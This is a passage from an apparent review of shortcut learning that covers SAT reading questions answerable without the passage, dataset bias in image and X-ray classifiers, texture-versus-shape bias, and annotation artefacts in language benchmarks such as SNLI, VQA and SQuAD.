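An earlier experiment fits less well with the idea that students pieced the passages together from the questions. In 1991 Katz, Blackburn and Lautenschlager shuffled the questions to make it harder to combine information from those on the same passage. According to FairTest, students who got the shuffled questions did not score significantly lower than those who got the normal order, and both groups scored above chance. The experimenters suggested that students might instead have relied on knowledge they shared with the question writers, or on general test-taking skill. Students can rule out some answers by plausibility alone, because question writers have to invent four wrong answers, and many of these will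 describe things that seldom happen or that nobody would bother to write about.

In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin of ETS reanalysed several of the critics' studies, added new data, and came to the opposite conclusion. They found that students without the passage guessed a larger share of answers correctly when they saw more questions from the same set. With more questions, each question's difficulty without the passage also became more similar to its difficulty with the passage. Freedle and Kostin attributed this to students looking for a coherent theme in whatever they are given, as they do when they read normally.

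The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A difference that is not statistically significant may still exist, and a student with a shuffled booklet can still notice that several questions mention Verrin. But if other questions help this much, that both supports and weakens the defence. Freedle and Kostin write that pooling information across questions improves guessing "artificially". A reader outside an exam never has a list of questions that reveals what the text is about. Students who guess this way may use the same mental process as readers, but they apply it to material that exists only because of the test's format.

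This could also explain why students without the passages did better on the revised SAT's reading questions than on the old ones. In the experiment that Katz and Lautenschlager published in 1994, they got 43% of the new questions right, against 36% of the old ones. The result is surprising because Education Week (1994) reports that the College Board lengthened the verbal part from 60 to 75 minutes to give more time to questions on longer passages and to critical reading, and one might expect such questions to depend more on the passages. If the longer passages came with more questions each, students had more to piece together. Each short passage on the current digital SAT has a single question, according to the College Board's *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?*, so students have no other questions about the same passage to draw on.

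Changing the format seems a better remedy than dropping every question that students can answer without the passage. Questions about the main idea are probably among the easiest to answer from the rest of the set, since the other questions have that idea in common. Dropping them would leave questions about small, unguessable details. This would reduce construct-irrelevant easiness but increase construct under-representation, because grasping the point of a text is a large part of understanding it. Careful question writing can also help. In *STARC* (2020), people who had not seen the passages scored 39.5% on RACE and 32.1% on OneStopQA. Both sets have four options per question, so the RACE score is about twice as far above the 25% expected from guessing.

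### What makes a question difficult

Two years before their work on guessing, Freedle and Kostin had defended the SAT in another way. In *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994), they looked at which reading questions are hard for candidates who do have the passages. Whether a passage is dense or simple should make a large difference to candidates' answers if they read it, but little difference if they mostly ignore it.

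*The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the reply by Katz and Lautenschlager, describes Freedle and Kostin's analysis. Freedle and Kostin took reading questions from the SAT and other college entrance exams and coded 65 variables, 46 describing the passage and 19 the question. They then ran a stepwise regression, which starts with the variable that best predicts difficulty and keeps adding the one that most improves the prediction until no addition helps enough. The passage variables accounted for a substantial part of the variation in difficulty, more than half in some analyses, while the question variables accounted for little.

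This is real evidence that candidates use the passages, but it rests on a doubtful assumption. Katz and Lautenschlager note that Freedle and Kostin assumed that the question variables measure the factors that don't depend on the passage. Variables such as the number of words in a question, or whether an option contains "not", don't capture how well option C in one question fits with option B in another. If they predict little, that may be because they are poor measures of what students do without a passage. A much more direct measure is how many students get each question right without the passage, and Katz and colleagues had found that this correlates with the question's difficulty when the passage is present.

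Passage variables have the reverse problem, because questions share features of the passage they are about. For example, a passage on an abstract subject will usually have abstract questions, so its abstractness could predict which questions are hard even for people who never saw the passage.

Freedle and Kostin explain their method more fully in *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?* (1999), a study of 337 listening questions about 69 short talks from the TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language. They measured each question's difficulty by its equated delta, an ETS index that is higher for harder questions and is adjusted for differences in ability between the groups who take different versions of an exam. Each value was based on about 2,000 candidates. They tried to predict difficulty from 11 variables describing only the question, 31 describing only the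 talk, and 39 that required both, such as how many words from the talk reappear in an option. They traced at least a third of the variation in difficulty mainly to the talks, and very little to the questions alone.

That comparison somewhat favored the variables that involved the talk, because there were 70 of them and only 11 that described just the question. A larger set of predictors will account for more variation by luck. In a sample of 337, 70 columns of random numbers would together account for about 21% of the variation on average, and 11 would account for about 3%. Stepwise regression keeps only some of the variables, so it would account for less by luck, but the larger set would still have an advantage. Luck can't explain all the results, though. Of the 81 variables, 43 were significantly correlated with difficulty when taken one at a time, and about four would be expected by chance.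 The question variables did no worse individually than the others, since 7 of the 11 (64%) were significant, compared with 36 of the 70 (51%) that involved the talk.

Freedle and Kostin make fairly modest claims for such an analysis. They distinguish levels of validity, the lowest of which requires only that some property of the text significantly affects difficulty. A higher level requires properties of the text to matter more than those of the questions. Reaching the lowest level refutes the claim that candidates need not attend to the text. But Katz and colleagues had claimed only that other factors contribute substantially, which can also be true of a test that reaches this level. For instance, if questions' difficulty without the passage had a correlation of 0.6 with their difficulty with it, the former would account for 36% of the variation in the latter, leaving 64% for everything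 else.

### Putting the passage back

By the end of the 1990s, few researchers doubted that students could beat chance without the passages. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999) tested two parallel forms of the revised exam, with and without the passages. Students without the passages again did much better than chance, and their scores correlated strongly with their SAT verbal scores. The study classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed and concluded that performance on the reading section is "primarily associated with factors unrelated to reading the passage".

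Most of the evidence for this conclusion about students who have the passage comes from students who don't. As with models given partial input, success without the passage shows only that students did not need it for those questions. Someone who could have guessed that Verrin walked the coast may still read the passage and answer from the sentence that mentions it. A strong correlation between scores with and without the passage does not show how students answer when they have it, since general verbal ability would help in both conditions.

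Meredyth Daneman and Brenda Hannon addressed this gap in 2001, in *Using Working Memory Theory to Investigate the Construct Validity of Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Tests Such as the SAT*. They used working memory span, a measure of how much a person can hold in mind while also processing something else. In the classic version of the task, people read unrelated sentences and then recall the last word of each. Span predicts reading comprehension well, probably because a reader has to remember earlier parts of a text while taking in the next. Daneman and Hannon compared how well span predicted SAT reading performance when students used strategies that relied more on the passages or more on the questions. They concluded that the test appears to draw on reading comprehension, as long as students do at least some reading of the passages.

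This is better evidence on the disputed point than another score obtained without the passage, because it concerns what students do when they have the text. It is still indirect, since working memory span predicts performance on many demanding tasks. A link between span and scores shows that a task makes demands like those of reading, but other kinds of careful reasoning might make the same demands.

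A more direct method would be to change the passage so that it contradicts the guess, much as Pfungst straightened up at the wrong moment to see whether Hans would follow the cue. One could rewrite the passage about Verrin so that the later maps differed because of a more skilful engraver, and leave the questions unchanged. Students who use the passage would then choose the engraver, while those who rely on what the questions suggest would still choose the walk along the coast and be wrong. Relying on the questions in this way is a shortcut by the working definition, even though it takes verbal skill.

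Even students who passed this test might not have understood much. Freedle and Kostin included overlapping words among their variables because people may tend to choose an option that repeats words from the text. If the new passage contained the phrase "a more skilful engraver", a student could match it to option B without following the argument. That student would score at chance without the passage and do well with it, so the question would look good on every measure of passage dependence.

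## Image classifiers that rely on the wrong cue, from 2011

Koretz and colleagues exposed score inflation by giving pupils a test that their schools had stopped using. In 2011, two computer vision researchers similarly tested image classifiers on photographs from datasets other than the one each had been trained on.

### A classifier that recognises datasets

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to identify which of twelve well-known image collections a photograph came from, using 1,000 photographs from each. The makers of most of these collections had intended them to be as varied as possible. The classifier was right on 39% of new photographs, compared with 8% expected by chance, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as training examples were added.

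Some of this is unsurprising, because one collection had more city scenes and another had single objects on plain backgrounds. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the game using only cars, cropped from the photographs in five of the datasets. The classifier still got 61% right, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 mostly had cars seen from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

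A recognisable dataset is a problem only if classifiers learn its peculiarities instead of the object. To check this, Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks photographs with cars above those without. A random ranking would have scored about 5%. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the other five.

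Comparing a classifier's score on the dataset it was trained on with its scores on other datasets can be misleading, because some datasets are easier than others. Classifiers trained to recognise people using ImageNet, a very large collection of web photographs, scored 20.7% on ImageNet and an average of 33.9% on other datasets. The overall averages for cars don't have this problem, because every dataset counts equally in both the same-dataset average and the cross-dataset average.

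Torralba and Efros suggest several causes, including how people choose and frame photographs and how they label them. The least obvious is the choice of negative examples, the photographs that do not show the object. If a dataset's negative examples for "car" include no buses, a classifier is not penalized in training for calling a bus a car. When they tested car and person detectors against negative examples from all six datasets, performance fell by about 20% on three of the datasets.

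These classifiers used image features that researchers had designed by hand, not neural networks, so the problem predates deep learning. It has also persisted with bigger datasets. Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the test with modern neural networks and three huge web collections in *A Decade’s Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024). The best network identified which collection an image came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They point out that better models may exploit any remaining bias more effectively, which would partly offset efforts to reduce it.

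### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

Datasets differ in many ways at once, so a drop in accuracy between them does not show which cue a classifier was using. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) narrowed the difference to location by using pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer decides what to frame.

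The pictures came from 20 places in the American Southwest. The network learned to name 15 kinds of animal, such as bobcats and coyotes, from pictures taken at ten of these places. The same-distribution test used pictures taken at the same ten places on different days. The changed-distribution test used pictures from nine places the network had never seen, in the same region and with broadly the same mix of animals.

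| What the network saw | Error at familiar places | Error at new places |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only a rectangle around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping the pictures to remove most of the background cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but the network still made more than twice as many errors at new places. The remaining gap could come from the background still visible in a rectangle around a coyote, or from the lighting, type of camera and viewing angle, which also vary from place to place. The experiment shows that something about the location mattered a great deal, but not exactly what.

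Beery and colleagues' paper is better known for a picture of a cow on a beach than for its camera-trap tests. Geirhos and colleagues cite the picture as evidence that networks use grass to recognise cows, but it comes from a much smaller demonstration, in which Beery and colleagues gave three photographs of cows to a commercial labelling service and printed its top five labels for each. The service labelled the cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. It gave a cow on a beach only labels such as "water" and "seashore", and it labelled the third photograph, also taken by the water, "mammal" but not "cow". "Cow" could have come sixth, and the photographs differed in more than the presence of grass. The camera-trap pictures are far better evidence, and researchers still use them. *WildIng* (2026), which describes a model meant to keep working when the region changes, tests it on the same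 American pictures and on others from the Serengeti.

### Hospitals and pneumonia

In medicine, the equivalent of a new location is a new hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both to detect pneumonia.

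The results below are AUCs (areas under the curve). An AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
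| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks did significantly worse at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. The 0.931 in the last row, for two hospitals together, needs explaining because the same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when they were tested separately.

Pneumonia was much more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). Of the two hospitals' combined X-rays, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of those with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without it. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one therefore gets an AUC of 0.861.

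The network trained on both hospitals fell to 0.815 in Indiana. That was still higher than either of the other two networks scored there, so the second hospital's data did not obviously make it worse at finding pneumonia. The trouble is that its own same-distribution test made it look much better than it was. (The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.)

The X-rays reveal which hospital they came from, so the network could have used the hospital as a cue. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own. Geirhos and colleagues write that the pneumonia detector itself had learned to identify hospitals, but this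 test showed only that the X-rays contain the information needed to do so, not that the detector used it.

Another experiment comes closer to proving that. Zech and colleagues put together sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changing only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Making the hospital a better predictor of pneumonia raised the score on X-rays from the same hospitals and lowered it on those from Indiana, as one would expect if the network relied on the hospital.

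Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube. This might work at every hospital, because doctors everywhere use tubes, but it would be useless for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Tags, text markers and beer

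An experimenter has to suspect a cue before testing for it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, tried to find cues that nobody had suspected. For each photograph, they made a heat map of the pixels that contributed to the classifier's score, then used a program to group similar heat maps. If a classifier relies on the same cue in many photographs, their heat maps should form a group.

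They applied this method to an older type of classifier, not a neural network, and to PASCAL VOC 2007, one of the six datasets in Torralba and Efros's comparison. For one group of horse photographs, the heat map highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the dataset's horse photographs. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the photograph "horse". As with Pfungst's mistimed head movements, the cue alone was enough to produce a wrong answer. The benchmark had not revealed the problem because the test photographs carried the tag too.

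The COVID-19 pandemic produced an extreme version of the pneumonia problem. Developers in a hurry often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so the diagnosis could be predicted almost perfectly from the source of the image. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on such data. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources but below 0.8 on X-rays from other hospitals. Heat maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs.

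Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks on knee X-rays from a large arthritis study to predict whether patients drank beer and whether they ate refried beans. Unlike the targets in all the earlier cases, neither habit is something the image could show. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

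The networks did better than guessing on patients they had not seen, but that isn't evidence that beer leaves a mark on the knee. An X-ray contains information about the patient's sex and race, the clinic and the equipment, and people's diets vary with most of these. The researchers tried to remove such differences, but this helped only a little because the networks used others.

The beer example is useful because the conclusion is obviously absurd. If the same network had predicted a plausible disease with an AUC of 0.73, a reader might have believed that it had found an early sign of the disease. Testing at another hospital might not have exposed the mistake. If men drink more beer than women in both cities, a network that recognises men's knees will do better than chance in both. As with the SAT, the score may be sound even if a particular interpretation of it is wrong.

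### An elephant in the shape of a cat

A classifier can also rely on a property of the object itself that people would consider secondary, rather than on something outside the object, such as a background, tag or token. Convolutional networks could classify pictures whose overall layout had been scrambled, and they were bad at recognising sketches, which have outlines but no surface detail. These findings did not fit the view, common until about 2018, that such networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

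Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) set shape and texture against each other in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNN stands for convolutional neural network). They used "texture" to mean a pattern that looks much the same all over, such as fur, elephant skin or a crowd of bottles. They used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck. They kept only photographs that all four of the networks they were testing classified correctly.

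They then merged the photographs in pairs using style transfer, which adjusts an image until a network's responses to it have the layout of one photograph and the overall statistics of another. One result was a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard network, gave "Indian elephant" its highest score for that picture, 64%.

Ten people saw 1,280 of these pictures for a fifth of a second each and clicked on one of 16 icons to say what they had seen. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated the share that matched the shape. That share was 95.9% for people, but 42.9% for the network AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

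To see whether a network could learn to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate under most kinds of noise and distortion, though not under blur. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the correct category was among its top five guesses 82.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a network trained on those photographs. The ordinary network's score fell to 16.4% on the repainted pictures. Its reliance on texture failed under a change that recognition by shape would largely survive, so it fits the working definition of a shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues suggested at the time that it might be one.

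Shape does not seem to be especially hard for convolutional networks to learn. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, and found that the networks learned to classify them by shape at least as easily as by texture. They traced much of the bias toward texture to the standard practice of training on random crops, which may contain as little as 8% of the picture. A small crop of a cat often shows its fur without its outline.

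Hermann and colleagues raised the share of shape choices from 19.5% to 62.2% by using larger crops, adding blur, noise and colour changes, and training for longer. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on human-drawn sketches but fell from 76.6% to 71.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. As with the cows, a developer who relied on the usual benchmark would choose the classifier that uses the shortcut more.

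### Artefacts in the test for texture

The merged pictures became a standard test, and researchers later found that the test had artefacts of its own. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, list three faults:

- The "texture" in the pictures also contains colours and pieces of shape, such as parts of a chair.
- It covers the background as well as the object, so there is more of it than there is of the shape.
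- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

The original paper has some evidence on the last two points. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut the textures out along an object's silhouette, leaving the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker, as expected if the background texture had contributed to it. The icons probably matter less. Another group of people often chose the shape even when told to ignore it and choose the texture, and an icon is unlikely to have overridden a direct instruction.

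Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often can't tell what the textures are. They measured how much people agreed about each cue, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures. If people could not recognise a texture, their choice of the shape is weak evidence of which cue they prefer.

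The score is also a problem because it is a ratio, so a network that identifies the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. The ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues used as a baseline matched the shape in 11.7% of the pictures and the texture in 48.4%, so its answers to the remaining 40% did not count.

Kim and colleagues built a new test with clearer pictures, which show shape and texture separately, and a score based on how highly the network ranks the right answer among all the ImageNet categories. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. The new result is weaker evidence against a texture preference than it appears, because the choice of categories probably pushed it towards balance. Kim and colleagues chose ten categories that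 people know by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they know by texture, such as strawberries, and made sure that networks could recognise both. Unlike the old test, the new one also doesn't show which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that the conflict test is the wrong way to measure which cue a network relies on. A network might follow texture when the cues disagree only because texture is more conspicuous, yet depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the picture into square tiles and shuffling them. Nine large tiles break up the overall outline ("global shape"), and 36 small ones also break up the parts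 ("local shape").

The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what each network, or the 20 human participants, scored on the original photographs.

| | Texture weakened | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
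| MobileNetV3 | 76.1% | 79.5% | 21.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture, but nearly three quarters without local shape. The second loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network needs only small patches of texture, because each of the 36 tiles was about 37 pixels wide and its contents were intact. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the apparent texture bias may have been a reliance on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel.

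A weakness of their comparison is that the two treatments were not equally strong. By their own measurements, shuffling 36 tiles removed about 82% of the shape information, whereas the smoothing filter removed about 48% of the texture. Shuffling also creates a grid of false edges that were not in the network's training images. They mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, and these may be unusually rich in the cues that such a network uses.

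Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the treatments comparable. They measured how much harder each treatment made it for a simple statistical method to separate the categories, then compared treatments that had similar effects on this measure. All five convolutional networks they tested, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy when the treatment targeted texture. This is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

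The study by Jiang and colleagues does not settle the matter either. They replaced both of the main treatments, using ordinary blur to suppress texture and smooth warping to disrupt shape. But blur also softens outlines. On two measures of shape, the blurred pictures kept 79% and 57% of the original signal, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to lost shape. The measure of damage is also questionable, because they fitted it to the same 800 photographs on which they then used it. With up to 512 dimensions and so few photographs, some of the apparent separation between categories is probably luck.

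There is good evidence that ImageNet-trained networks often follow texture in the merged pictures, but whether they rely on it more than on shape in ordinary photographs is still unclear, because the result depends on how each cue is removed. There may be no general answer, since the useful cue varies with the task. Dai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, trained networks to tell pigs from other animals. Blurring away the pigs' hair hurt performance more when the other animals were hippos, walruses and sea lions than when they were cats, dogs and lions, which are hairy too. Burgert and colleagues likewise found that texture mattered most in aerial and satellite images, where a field or a housing estate has no fixed outline. Using texture in those images is hardly a shortcut, because texture is much of what defines the category.

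### What newer training has changed

The two ResNet-50 rows in Burgert's table are for the same network design, trained differently. The newer training, which lasts longer and alters the photographs in more ways, raised the accuracy that survived without local shape from 28% to 62%. CLIP ViT did as well as people, at 76%. It is a transformer, which compares patches of an image with one another instead of sliding filters across it, and it learned from photographs paired with captions. But two other fairly recent networks, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, kept only 22% and 24%.

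Some of the improvement may come from practice with damaged pictures. Newer training methods often blank out part of a photograph, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge resembles shuffling tiles. A network trained this way may handle damaged pictures better while still relying on the same cues in whole ones.

The old test is also still in use, and its results vary. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) reports a texture bias of 76% for VGG-16, close to the original 83%, but only 55% for ResNet-50, which originally had 78%. Texture bias therefore depends on the particular trained network and how it is scored, and the design alone is not enough to predict it.

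Better use of shape would not stop networks from relying on hospital markers in X-rays or on the photographer's tag. A network can recognise every shape in an X-ray and still use the metal token, which also has a clear shape. As long as the token predicts the diagnosis in the training data, using it lowers the loss. The same is true of backgrounds, which still misled ordinarily trained networks in Roder and Schweighofer's 2026 experiment with birds.

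## Language datasets that give away their answers, from 2016

The metal tokens and photographers' tags in image datasets came from how hospitals and photographers work, but the artefacts in language datasets often come from the habits of the people who write the examples. These habits can give away the answer, as when teachers make the correct option the longest.

### Sentences written to order

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly either (neutral). Researchers adopted the task as a general test of language understanding because almost any part of a sentence's meaning can affect the answer.

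The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), from 2015, has about 570,000 such pairs. Its makers showed captions of photographs to crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay, and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. The instructions included this example:

| | |
|---|---|
| Premise | Two dogs are running through a field. |
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
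| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found signs that workers followed a few routines. For an entailment, workers often replaced a word with a more general one, such as "animal" for "dog". For a neutral sentence, they added a reason, a purpose or an adjective such as "tall". To contradict a caption, they used words like "nobody", or wrote that the person in the photograph was sleeping. "Cat" also suggests a contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Some of these routines appear in the example above, so workers may have picked them up from it.

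The labels are still correct, since "The man is sleeping" contradicts a caption about a man surfing. But a classifier can learn to associate "sleeping" with contradiction and ignore the caption.

To measure how far this can go, researchers use a partial-input test called a hypothesis-only test, in which they train and test a model on the hypotheses alone. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier based only on which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. The table also covers MultiNLI, a later dataset that crowd workers wrote in the same way from more varied texts, including fiction and telephone calls.

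| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Best model that Gururangan and colleagues tested with both sentences | 86.5% | 77.0% |

If chance means always guessing the most common label, Gururangan's simple classifier achieves 63% of the best model's above-chance performance on SNLI and 44% on MultiNLI. Because these percentages compare two different models, they describe the datasets rather than either model.

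Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and on six of them the hypothesis-only model scored higher than always guessing the most common label would. Its gains over that baseline were proportionally largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which workers had written the hypotheses. Other ways of making a dataset can also leave artefacts. In one dataset, software had produced many of the false hypotheses by swapping in a wrong word, and the broken grammar made them easier to identify.

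Another dataset covered properties, with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient". The hypothesis-only model scored 87%, compared with 65% for always guessing the most common label. Experts are sentient and campaigns are not, so the model was probably relying on what the words mean, much as SAT candidates could rule out implausible answers without the passage. This is a reason to prefer questions that need the premise, but it is a different fault from a link between "cat" and contradiction.

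Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that see both sentences rely on the artefacts. They called a test question "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" otherwise. On SNLI, the best model scored 93.4% on easy questions and 72.7% on hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts and that most of their success comes from the easy questions.

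The figures support a weaker claim. About 72% of the model's correct answers were to easy questions, but easy questions made up 67% of the test. A model that used only the classifier's cues would have got every hard question wrong, and this one got nearly three-quarters of them right. The 21-point gap in accuracy between easy and hard questions could come from artefacts, or from easy questions also being simpler when one reads the premise.

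### Tennis, two and yes

In visual question answering, a system sees a photograph and answers a question about it. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, showed that in VQA, a widely used dataset, the question alone was often enough to guess the answer. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because people had written the questions while looking at the photographs and rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless they could see it.

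The opening words of a question often predicted its answer. Questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, while "Is the man standing" usually had the answer "no". Making "yes" and "no" equally common overall would not have removed this cue, so Goyal and colleagues balanced the dataset question by question. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. A system that uses only the question gives the same answer for the original and the chosen photograph, so it must get at least one wrong.

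| Model | Trained and tested on the original dataset | Trained on the original, tested on the rebalanced | Trained and tested on the rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA contest | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% |

Goyal and colleagues took the contest winner's six-point fall as evidence that it had learned to exploit the wording of questions. The question-only model fell by seven points, which supports them. Seeing the photograph added about 12 points before the change and 13 after it, so the drop came from the part of the score that required no photograph. Training on the rebalanced data raised the photograph's contribution to 15 points, or to 16 when the researchers used all of the new data, which gave them about twice as much data.

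The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph, such as one in which the banana was not yellow. For about 9%, the new photograph had the same answer as the old one.

### Reading tests for machines

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested machines in much the same way that Katz and colleagues had tested SAT candidates. They trained models on versions of reading comprehension datasets in which either the questions or the passages were useless. They made these versions by assigning questions to passages at random, or by replacing each passage with random text that still contained the possible answers.

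| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What, missing names in news | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN, missing names in news | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD, answers copied from the passage | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

(The SQuAD scores measure the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.)

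The children's book questions had ten options, so random guessing would get 10% right. The question-only model retained 63% of the performance above that level. On similar questions with missing prepositions, a different model scored slightly higher without the story (56.9%) than with it (55.2%). This isn't surprising, since the words on either side of a gap usually determine whether "in" or "of" belongs there.

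Kaushik and Lipton suspected that models tested on Who-did-What were memorising facts about particular people. A name that is often the answer in training is a good guess even without the question. The CNN dataset prevents this by replacing names with codes, and Kaushik and Lipton judged it and SQuAD to be better constructed. But a CNN passage has about 26 possible answers on average, so a random guess is right roughly 4% of the time, and a model given only the passage still retained nearly half of the above-chance performance.

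SQuAD's very low scores are partly a result of its format. A model has to pick out the exact words of the answer, which is hard to do in a jumble of unrelated text. A dataset can also pass both of these tests and still reward shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added simple misleading sentences to SQuAD passages. The scores of leading models dropped drastically, although the models had both the question and the passage.

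### When the cue points the wrong way

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether natural language inference (NLI) models take the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. A hypothesis-only test cannot detect this shortcut because it depends on both sentences.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Answer by the overlap rule |
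|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Entailment | Entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Not entailment | Entailment |

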